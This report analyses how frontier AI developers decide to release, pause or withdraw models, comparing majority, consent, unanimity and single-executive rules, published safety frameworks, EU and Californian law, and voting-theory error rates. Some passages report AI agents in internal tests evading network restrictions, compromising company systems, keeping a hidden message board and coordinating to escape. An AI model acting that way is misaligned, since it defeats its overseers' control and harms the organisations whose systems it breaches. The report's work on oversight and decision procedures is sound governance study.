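# Decision rules for releasing or pausing frontier AI models inside the companies that build them

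## The decision, the four rules and the two kinds of error

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several times a year, such a company has to decide whether to go ahead with something that might be dangerous, such as releasing a new model to the public, giving it to its own staff or training the next one. This is usually called a go/no-go decision. Test results inform the decision, but people make it, and when they disagree, the outcome can depend on the rule they use to combine their opinions. The company has four main rules to choose from. Under the first, one executive decides. Under the second, a majority decides. Under the third, called consent, the proposal passes unless somebody has a reasoned objection that the group cannot resolve. Under the fourth, everybody must agree.

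In a hypothetical case, a company has finished training a model and plans to launch it in nine days. The test report is clean except for one result. In a trial of whether the model helps novices plan work with a dangerous pathogen, those who used it did somewhat better than those who did not, though the difference could be due to chance. Five people meet to discuss the result. The chief executive, the head of research and the head of product want to release the model, the head of security is unsure, and the head of safety testing is against releasing it.

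The company's written policy may not settle what happens next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' safety frameworks, the published policies specifying which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. One criterion was the protocol for go/no-go decisions. One framework scored 75% on it for a detailed process that ends with "a leadership team" approving the model or asking for more work. The graders still wanted to know who makes the decision and when. The framework also doesn't specify what happens if the leadership team splits three to one with one member unsure.

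### Which decisions a company can take back

Public release is the best known of these decisions, and it comes in degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which customers use the model over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers. The same five people may also have to decide whether to start or continue a training run, whether to withdraw a model already in use, and whether to allow internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff or systems).

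Companies often deploy a model internally before releasing it, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how they make that decision. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Developers increasingly use their best models for AI research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists misuse, security failures and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) among the risks of internal deployment. Companies can also make this decision in stages. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that wait hopelessly short.

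A company can reverse some of these steps, but not the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Once they are published, the developer cannot roll back all the copies, because other people may have stored or rehosted them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The developer also cannot force anyone to install a fix, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that there is no longer a central point for monitoring how people use or alter the model, and that watermarks and fingerprints for tracing copies are harder to sustain in open models.

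The company can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. A paused training run can usually resume from its last saved state, though the company loses the time. Reversibility therefore reduces the damage from a mistake without removing it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, make the same point about groups in which any one member can act alone. The problem is worst when the act is irreversible, but even a reversible act can do harm before anyone notices, and undoing it wastes resources.

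### Five opinions under four rules

Under the single-executive rule, one person decides, and the other four can affect the decision only by persuading that person. Given the same five opinions, the company releases the model if the chief executive decides and holds it if the head of safety testing does.

Majority rule requires more than half of the members to vote for release. Three of the five want to release, so the company releases. The unsure member and the opposed member have the same effect here, since neither adds a vote in favour. A supermajority rule requires a larger fixed share. If that share is two-thirds, four of the five must vote in favour, so the release fails.

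Details of the voting procedure can change these results. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a guide for companies that want such an oversight body, discusses whether to require a majority of all members or only of those present, how many must attend for a vote to be valid (the quorum), and whether members may abstain. If the head of security abstains and the company counts only votes cast, the release that just failed now passes, because three out of four votes is more than two-thirds. If the quorum is three and a majority of those present is enough, two of the five members can approve a release.

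Under consent, a proposal passes unless a member raises a reasoned objection that the group does not resolve. Members don't have to be enthusiastic, so the head of security's doubts alone do not block the release. The head of safety testing can block it, but needs a more specific reason than a general dislike of the launch. It would probably be enough to object that the pathogen result may be real and that the trial has not been repeated with more people. The group then tries to meet the objection, perhaps by repeating the trial or by changing the proposal so that a few hundred vetted customers get the model first. If that satisfies the objector, the release goes ahead.

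How a consent rule works in practice depends on what counts as a reason to object and who judges the objection. A few developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case gives an objector a definite claim to attack, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that it cannot rule out unknown risks. An objector who fears that the tests missed something altogether may have no evidence to offer. Consent becomes majority rule with more discussion if a majority can dismiss an objection as unreasonable, and it comes close to unanimity if only the objector can declare the objection resolved.

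Unanimity requires every member to vote for the proposal. Two people now block it, so satisfying the head of safety testing is not enough. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, members abstain because they feel badly informed, are uncertain, or mildly disapprove but do not want to actively oppose the decision. An abstention for any of these reasons is enough to hold back a model under unanimity, but under consent it does so only if the member turns it into an objection.

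### Advice, decision, veto and override

So far all five people have had a real say. In many companies some of them would not, and the organisation chart may not show this. The decision-maker settles the matter, and an adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore. A veto lets one person or body block a change alone. An override is the power to proceed, or to stop, against another body's decision or advice.

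In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that recommending a stop, requesting a delay and publishing a concern are different from stopping. They say that the companies build the models and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine models and give warnings but cannot stop anything.

These powers differ in what happens after the head of safety testing says no. If the chief executive can release the model anyway, the "no" was advice, however senior the adviser. If the launch cannot go ahead, it was a veto. If the board of directors can reverse the refusal, it was a veto subject to override, and its strength depends on how hard the override is to use. *How to design an AI ethics board* describes a hypothetical company that signs a contract with an outside ethics board, under which the company's directors may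 override a decision only with the same voting majority that the ethics board achieved. The company could still break the contract, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for the breach. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish a map of who holds each power, who can override it, and which body must hear about the override.

A veto over a launch also does not give its holder the power to stop a model that is already running. An officer who must sign off on a launch can block it by refusing, but withdrawing the model afterward is a new change that someone has to decide to make.

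### What happens when nobody decides

The default is what happens if the group reaches no decision. For an unreleased model, the default is normally that it stays unreleased. For a model in use or a training run in progress, it is normally that things carry on. Apply the four rules to the same five opinions twice, once when the proposal is to release the model and once when the model is already out and the proposal is to withdraw it:

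| Rule | Proposal: release the model | Proposal: withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single executive (here the chief executive) | Released | Stays in use |
| Majority | Released, with three votes of five | Stays in use, with one vote of five for withdrawal |
| Consent | Held until the group resolves the objection | Stays in use if any of its three supporters has a reasoned objection to withdrawal |
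| Unanimity | Held | Stays in use |

Under consent and unanimity, the company keeps the model off the market in one column and on the market in the other, even though people's views of the model are the same in both. The outcomes differ because both rules favour the status quo.

The effect is stronger when opinion shifts. Say the model has been out for a month, reports of misuse have arrived, and four of the five now want to withdraw it. Under majority rule, they can. If withdrawal needs unanimity, the head of product, still confident in the model, can single-handedly keep it running by voting against withdrawal or merely abstaining. Requiring unanimity for release similarly lets one cautious person hold a model back. Bostrom and colleagues treat a member who can block a joint action as formally equivalent to one who can act alone, with the sign reversed, and they cite vetoes in the United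 Nations Security Council.

*How to design an AI ethics board* warns that too high a majority or quorum could "bias the board towards inaction". Inaction before a launch would hold the release, but during a training run it would let training continue.

An institution can choose what happens when its members don't reach agreement, and some have reversed this default. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, member countries could adopt a ruling in a trade dispute only by consensus, so a single objection blocked it, even one from the losing country. Under the World Trade Organization, as its *A unique contribution* explains, members adopt a ruling automatically unless they all agree to reject it, so a country that wants to block one has to persuade even its opponent in the case.

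American drug law made a similar change in 1962. Before then, according to Clarke's *50 Years*, an anniversary article from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, a recently hired medical officer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company's data were incomplete, and kept refusing under pressure. The drug was already on sale in Canada and 20 European and African countries, and thousands of children in Europe were born with severely malformed limbs. If the agency had stayed silent, the company could have sold the drug in the United States too. The new law gave the FDA 180 days and required it to explicitly approve a drug before any sale.

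An AI developer could do the same with a training run by having each approval expire at a fixed point, so that continuing requires a new vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for AI agents, which are programs that keep acting on a standing instruction. Each agent would have a named owner and an expiry date, and would stop unless someone renewed it.

### Wrong releases and wrong holds

A company can make two opposite mistakes. A wrong release is going ahead with a model or run that it should have held or stopped. A wrong hold is holding or pausing one that was safe enough to proceed. In the imagined meeting, nobody knows which mistake they risk making, because the pathogen result may be due to chance.

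A wrong release can cause the harms that the tests exist to catch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), names loss of control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Some of these harms can occur without a public release. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and erased their message board, but the agents had a new one within days of the tests restarting.

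A wrong hold does real harm too, most obviously by depriving people of the model's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the forecast is even roughly right, patients will die because of needless delays, though they won't know which delay was responsible.

A developer that pauses can also lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it rewrote in February 2026, that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification for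 the rewrite. When Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The argument deserves some suspicion, since it comes from a company that profits by going ahead. It also holds only if a rival is close behind and less careful, and if the leader uses its lead for safety work. It applies most strongly to training runs. A developer that delays a public launch while its own researchers keep using the model loses revenue, but it loses much less of its technical position than it would by pausing training, and its safety research can continue. The argument also doesn't rule out every delay, as Anthropic's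 own postponement shows.

The two kinds of error also affect different people. The people deciding feel a hold directly, through missed revenue and commitments to investors and suppliers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of the harm from a wrong release would fall on outsiders who have no vote. That gives a company reason to fear wrong holds more than the public would want.

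Fear of blame can also push decision-makers toward pausing. When a release goes badly, people can see the harm and who approved it, but a model that is never released rarely produces evidence that it was safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They want reviewers to judge the decision by what people knew at the time, checking whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. By that standard, the head of safety testing could be right to object even if the pathogen result later turned out to be due to chance.

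## What AI developers' published rules say

Most large developers have published at least part of their rules for releasing or pausing models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have since published one. These policies describe tests and thresholds in detail, but many only briefly cover who makes the final decision.

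### OpenAI's chief executive decides on releases

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of launch. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept any remaining risk.

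This is the single-executive rule. OpenAI's advisory group has no vote, and leadership can decide without it, so the group has no power to "filibuster" a launch by never finishing its advice. In the imagined case, the head of safety testing could spend all nine days arguing for a second pathogen trial, and the chief executive could still launch on the ninth.

One person, the chair, also makes any final decision the advisory group needs, and could recommend a release that every other member opposed. Leadership appoints the chair, and appoints the members for one-year terms. The group has to give leadership its reasons, but the framework doesn't require it to report how its members split.

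On paper, OpenAI's framework limits the chief executive. A model has "High" capability if, for example, it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. "Critical" capability includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. For models at that level, OpenAI also says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both promises make holding the default. But the chief executive decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, after the advisory group assesses both questions, so the strength of the limit depends on how the chief executive interprets the evidence.

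OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The board of directors may reverse the chief executive's decision, but a launch doesn't have to wait for the board to consider doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised an earlier version of the structure in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* for having no veto points and for treating decisions to proceed and to halt symmetrically. Mowshowitz wanted a risky deployment to need the agreement of all four groups in the chain, though people could disagree without automatically using their veto. OpenAI kept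 the symmetry in 2025, so the leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation whether the group favours release or a hold.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to explain how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older one covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. The new framework doesn't name the person who judges what is acceptable. A model within the limits "may be approved", and for more detail OpenAI refers readers to the appendix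 that gives the decision to the chief executive.

The newer document gives more guidance on ambiguous tests. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. If the imagined company did the same, it would treat the pathogen result as real for now and require the matching safeguards. It could still release the model if those safeguards were good enough.

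### OpenAI's individual vetoes over training runs

OpenAI has proposed a very different rule for training runs. On 28 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with its agents, it published guidelines on the safety documentation that a team should produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A safety case must cover how the training avoids producing misaligned behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors the model during the run. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond.

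The case next goes to several senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run, so if the head of safety objects, the head of research and the chief scientist have to persuade the head of safety or change the plan. They could outvote the head of safety if the three decided by majority.

The procedure is closer to unanimity than to consent, because any one reviewer can stop the run by refusing, and the published accounts mention no duty to justify the refusal. Whoever writes the dissent report must give reasons but has no veto. An unanswered objection in that report would block the run under a true consent rule, but here it does so only if it convinces one of the reviewers.

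It also isn't clear whether the chief executive can override the vetoes. The Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive all final decisions, but neither Wallstreetcn's article nor 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, mentions whether these include overriding a reviewer. If they do, the head of safety's veto holds only when the chief executive chooses to respect it.

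Under the guidelines, monitoring systems also raise priority alerts with a deadline, and the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time. This protects against a warning going unread, for example because it arrives at night. It offers less protection against a team that reads the warning and wants to continue, since acknowledging the alert appears to be enough to prevent the pause. OpenAI also wants the monitors to catch every known type of misbehaviour, and monitors that sensitive will usually produce more false alarms. Staff who see many false alarms may start acknowledging alerts out of habit.

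As of September 2026, OpenAI had begun to apply these rules but had not made them formal policy. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "initial guidelines", describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and says that the company is still working on a framework to codify the practices. 凤凰网 reports that each reviewer "should" have a veto, while 卜 presents the veto as a requirement. Both reports say the recommendations are being implemented and are likely to change.

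A reviewer's veto is also only as useful as the safety case under review. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover concludes that safety cases will rest on unprincipled judgements made under strong pressure to continue, and that companies may proceed dangerously with reviewers' approval. The paper discusses a scheme with outside auditors, but the worry is greater when all the reviewers work for the developer. Giving each reviewer a veto helps somewhat, because the pressure then has to sway every one of them.

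OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The review before internal deployment matters most here, because staff might otherwise start using a model before anyone had decided that they should.

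OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the older framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The rewrite could settle whether the chief executive can override the new vetoes.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers and the promise to pause

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in effect in 2025, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision. The officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, which committed the company to keeping the position filled.

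If the chief executive and the officer must both agree, the rule is unanimity between two people. The officer can then hold back a model that the chief executive wants to release, which no adviser at OpenAI can do under the Preparedness Framework. The policy didn't name anyone to break a tie. In practice, the officer's veto depends on whether they can disagree with the chief executive without losing their job.

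The same policy required stronger safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold. The two decision-makers could judge whether a model had crossed one, but if it had, they were not supposed to go ahead without adequate protection. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. If that failed, it promised tougher steps, which could include withdrawing the model or pausing training.

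Judging whether a model had crossed a threshold became harder as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that such a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which dropped the general promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If they are unsure about either, the policy doesn't require a delay, so the default has moved from pausing toward continuing development. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish detailed safety goals and Risk Reports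 that quantify the risk across its deployed models.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument was the collective action problem described earlier. This argument has some merit. A promise that a company is likely to reinterpret under pressure may protect people less than a public risk estimate that outsiders can criticise.

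Critics worried about losing the fixed thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time that danger might now build up gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. With a threshold, a company has to make a decision at a particular point, even if people disagree about where that point is. Without one, somebody has to call for a pause even though colleagues can always argue that the latest model is only slightly riskier than the last.

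Anthropic has amended the policy three times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company can still pause development whenever it considers that appropriate. Every developer has that freedom, so the clarification added no commitment that outsiders could hold the company to. Anthropic delayed a training run that November, but it did so voluntarily. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, request external review of Risk Reports.

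### Five developers that leave the voting rule open

The other large developers are vaguer about how their decision-makers decide. The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI published in 2025 mostly just name the group that decides, though the companies may have revised them since. Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates made the decision based on a staff recommendation, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

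Meta gave the release decision to a leadership team, which could approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Amazon's senior leadership reviewed the safeguards as part of deciding whether to release a model. xAI's February 2025 draft proposed an owner for each major risk but did not name anyone to approve a release.

The table classifies each developer under the four rules. "Unclear" means that the named group could be using any of them.

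| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block or reverse | Default | Nearest rule | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releases (2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board can reverse | High-capability model held until safeguards suffice | Single executive | Whether the chief executive must answer a negative recommendation |
| OpenAI, training runs (September 2026 guidelines) | Training team, with a colleague's dissent report | Senior research and safety leaders | Each reviewer | Run pauses if a priority alert goes unacknowledged | Unanimity | Whether a veto needs a reason, and whether the chief executive can override it |
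| Anthropic (2025 policy; default changed in 2026) | Staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two | Hold without adequate safeguards; since version 3, delay only under stated conditions | Unanimity of two | What happens if they disagree |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff, through a safety case | A corporate governance body | Not stated | Model at a critical level held until the body accepts the case | Unclear | How the body votes |
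| Microsoft (2025) | Staff | Executive officers or delegates | Not stated | Pause if the company cannot mitigate a risk | Single executive, or unclear if several decide | Whether one officer is enough |
| Meta (2025) | Staff | A leadership team | Not stated | Held until the team approves | Unclear | Who is on the team and how it votes |
| Amazon (2025) | Staff | Senior leadership | Not stated | Held until leadership approves the safeguards | Unclear | Who has to agree |
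| xAI (2025 draft) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | Who approves a release |

None of these developers commits to a majority vote or a quorum. A "leadership team" might count votes, talk until nobody objects, or defer to its most senior member. In the last case, the company has a single-executive rule, even if the document names a team. Outsiders can't tell which method a team uses, and its new members may not know either until the first serious disagreement.

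*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. It scored one company's go/no-go protocol at 75%, but overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not specify the capability at which the company would pause development. Because the go/no-go protocol was only one of the 65 criteria, a framework could earn credit for describing its tests and safeguards well even if it left the decision vague.

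### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter comes closest to a legal go/no-go rule. Signatories set criteria for acceptable systemic risk and may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, they must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. They must also assign responsibility within the company for overseeing and managing risk.

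The Code therefore makes holding the default, but it lets the company choose the acceptance criteria and who applies them. One executive can make the judgement, or a committee can make it under any voting rule. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document again refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions.

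California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's internal governance and explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer has 30 days to publish and justify any material change to the framework. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the revenue from a major model.

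SB 53 doesn't require anyone inside or outside the company to approve a release. A developer can lawfully let its chief executive decide alone, as long as it describes its process truthfully and follows it. So it matters which promises a company puts in its legal framework. OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework in May 2026, four months before it recommended individual vetoes over training runs. Unless OpenAI has since added those vetoes to the framework, a regulator would find it hard to argue that ignoring a veto breached it.

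### Published rules and actual practice

People can check a company against its published rule only if they can find out what the company did. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and publicly reported several small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal. The review led it to change its practice and to lengthen the policy's testing interval to six months.

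Such a rule shows much less about whether anyone listens to a warning. Months before OpenAI's agents escaped their tests, two employees told top executives that the company wasn't doing enough about security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations and promises an appropriate investigation, but it doesn't let a warning stop a test during the investigation.

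A company can change its safety staffing without changing its published decision chain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its preparedness team across existing teams. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team and says strong research leaders still cover each area and report to the head of safety. Either way, the Safety Advisory Group keeps the same formal powers, but the quality of its advice may depend on who prepares its reports.

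Formal rights to dissent also depend on people feeling safe enough to use them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute that they broke the working norms of the time and warn that colleagues are now guessing what is allowed. If colleagues are that unsure, whoever has to write the next dissent report may write a milder one. The company could still follow its procedure exactly and have a report on file, but the three senior leaders with vetoes might see no reason to use them.

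Many important decisions also never reach those leaders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring commitments, lists decisions that employees made during the summer's incidents: how to test an unreleased model with unknown abilities, whether to supervise it, what to do when models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume after a partial fix.

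## Voting theory: how each rule trades one error for the other

A framework that gives the decision to "a leadership team" doesn't specify how many members must agree, and that number can change a company's error rates many times over. Mathematicians have studied the question since 1785, when the French philosopher Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. It concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the truth, where more tosses make a correct majority more likely.

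Suppose the imagined company has five reviewers who judge independently, and each correctly judges 80% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. If one executive with the same accuracy decides alone, the company releases 20% of the unsafe models and holds 20% of the safe ones. A majority vote is wrong only when at least three of the five reviewers are wrong. The chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%, and four or five errors add another 0.7%. So a majority releases 5.8% of unsafe models and holds 5.8% of safe ones, less than a third of the executive's rate for each error.

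### How many approvals a release needs

Condorcet's theorem covers only majorities. Two economists, Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations at opposite extremes. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a "polyarchy" any one unit can approve it. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees that require some number of approvals in between. Each extra approval makes every project less likely to pass, whether it is good or bad, so the organisation accepts fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones. For the five reviewers, the figures are:

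| Votes needed to release | Wrong releases (share of unsafe models) | Wrong holds (share of safe models) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 0.03% |
| Two | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four | 0.7% | 26% |
| Five (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67% |

Under unanimity, an unsafe model is released only if all five reviewers are wrong (a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%), and a safe model only if all five are right (33%). Requiring four votes instead of a majority of three stops about 51 more of every 1,000 unsafe models. Requiring five instead of four stops only about six more, and it blocks another 410 of every 1,000 safe ones. If withdrawing a model also takes all five votes, the company leaves 67% of released unsafe models in use.

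A chain of sign-offs has the same error rates as a unanimous meeting but uses less of the reviewers' time, because the first refusal ends the process. On average, 3.4 of the five reviewers would examine a safe model, and 1.2 would examine an unsafe one. But Sah and Stiglitz note that reviewing in sequence takes longer from start to finish, and competitors may act in the meantime.

### When any one member can release

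If any one of the five may release a model alone, the company releases 67% of unsafe models and holds only 0.03% of safe ones. This can happen even if all five are careful and want only what is best for the public, because the least worried person decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse, several people each estimate the value of an action and go ahead if their estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the reverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate moves further above the true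 value.

A company can end up with this rule without choosing it, for example if each of five team leaders can give staff access to an untested model. Similarly, if five competing companies have equally dangerous models and each decides alone whether to publish the weights, the most optimistic company decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among everyone able to act, which in their calculations comes close to the best possible result. Even letting the tallest person decide works much better than letting each person act alone. People who can't communicate could instead use a higher threshold, acting only if their own estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when there are two of them, or above 1 when there are four.

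Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives some reason to doubt this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. In an AI company, though, the closest parallel to Ellsberg is an employee who discloses a danger. A company can protect that employee's freedom to speak without letting any one person release a model.

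### How the cost of each error changes the best rule

Whether 67% is too many wrong holds depends on how much worse a wrong release would be. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out the best rule for a choice between two options. If the members are equally skilled, the group should require a fixed number of votes, which depends on their skill, how bad each error would be, and how likely each option was to be right before anyone voted.

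Suppose 10% of the models that reach the five reviewers are unsafe. Before the vote, the odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1. Each reviewer votes to release 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so a vote for release is four times as likely if the model is safe. Each vote for release therefore multiplies the odds by four, and each vote against divides them by four. After k votes for release and 5 − k against, the odds that the model is safe are:

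9 × 4^k ÷ 4^(5−k) = 9 × 4^(2k−5)

If a wrong release is R times as bad as a wrong hold, the company should release the model when the odds that it is safe are greater than R. Two of five votes for release give odds of 2.25 to 1 and three give 36 to 1, so a majority rule is best when R is between 2.25 and 36. Four votes give 576 to 1, so requiring four is best when R is between 36 and 576. Five votes give 9,216 to 1, so unanimity is best when R is between 576 and 9,216. Above that, the company should hold the model even if all five vote to release it. If the two errors are equally bad, two votes are enough because most models were safe to begin with.

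The next table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 models, 90 safe and 10 unsafe. Each wrong hold counts as 1.

| Rule | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One executive, without advice | 38 | 218 | 2,018 |
| Majority | 11 | 63 | 584 |
| Four of five | 24 | 30 | 91 |
| Unanimity | 61 | 61 | 64 |
| Never release anything | 90 | 90 | 90 |

At R = 100, an executive deciding alone causes more than twice as much expected damage as never releasing anything. One person's approval raises the odds that a model is safe only to 36 to 1, and release is justified only when those odds exceed 100 to 1.

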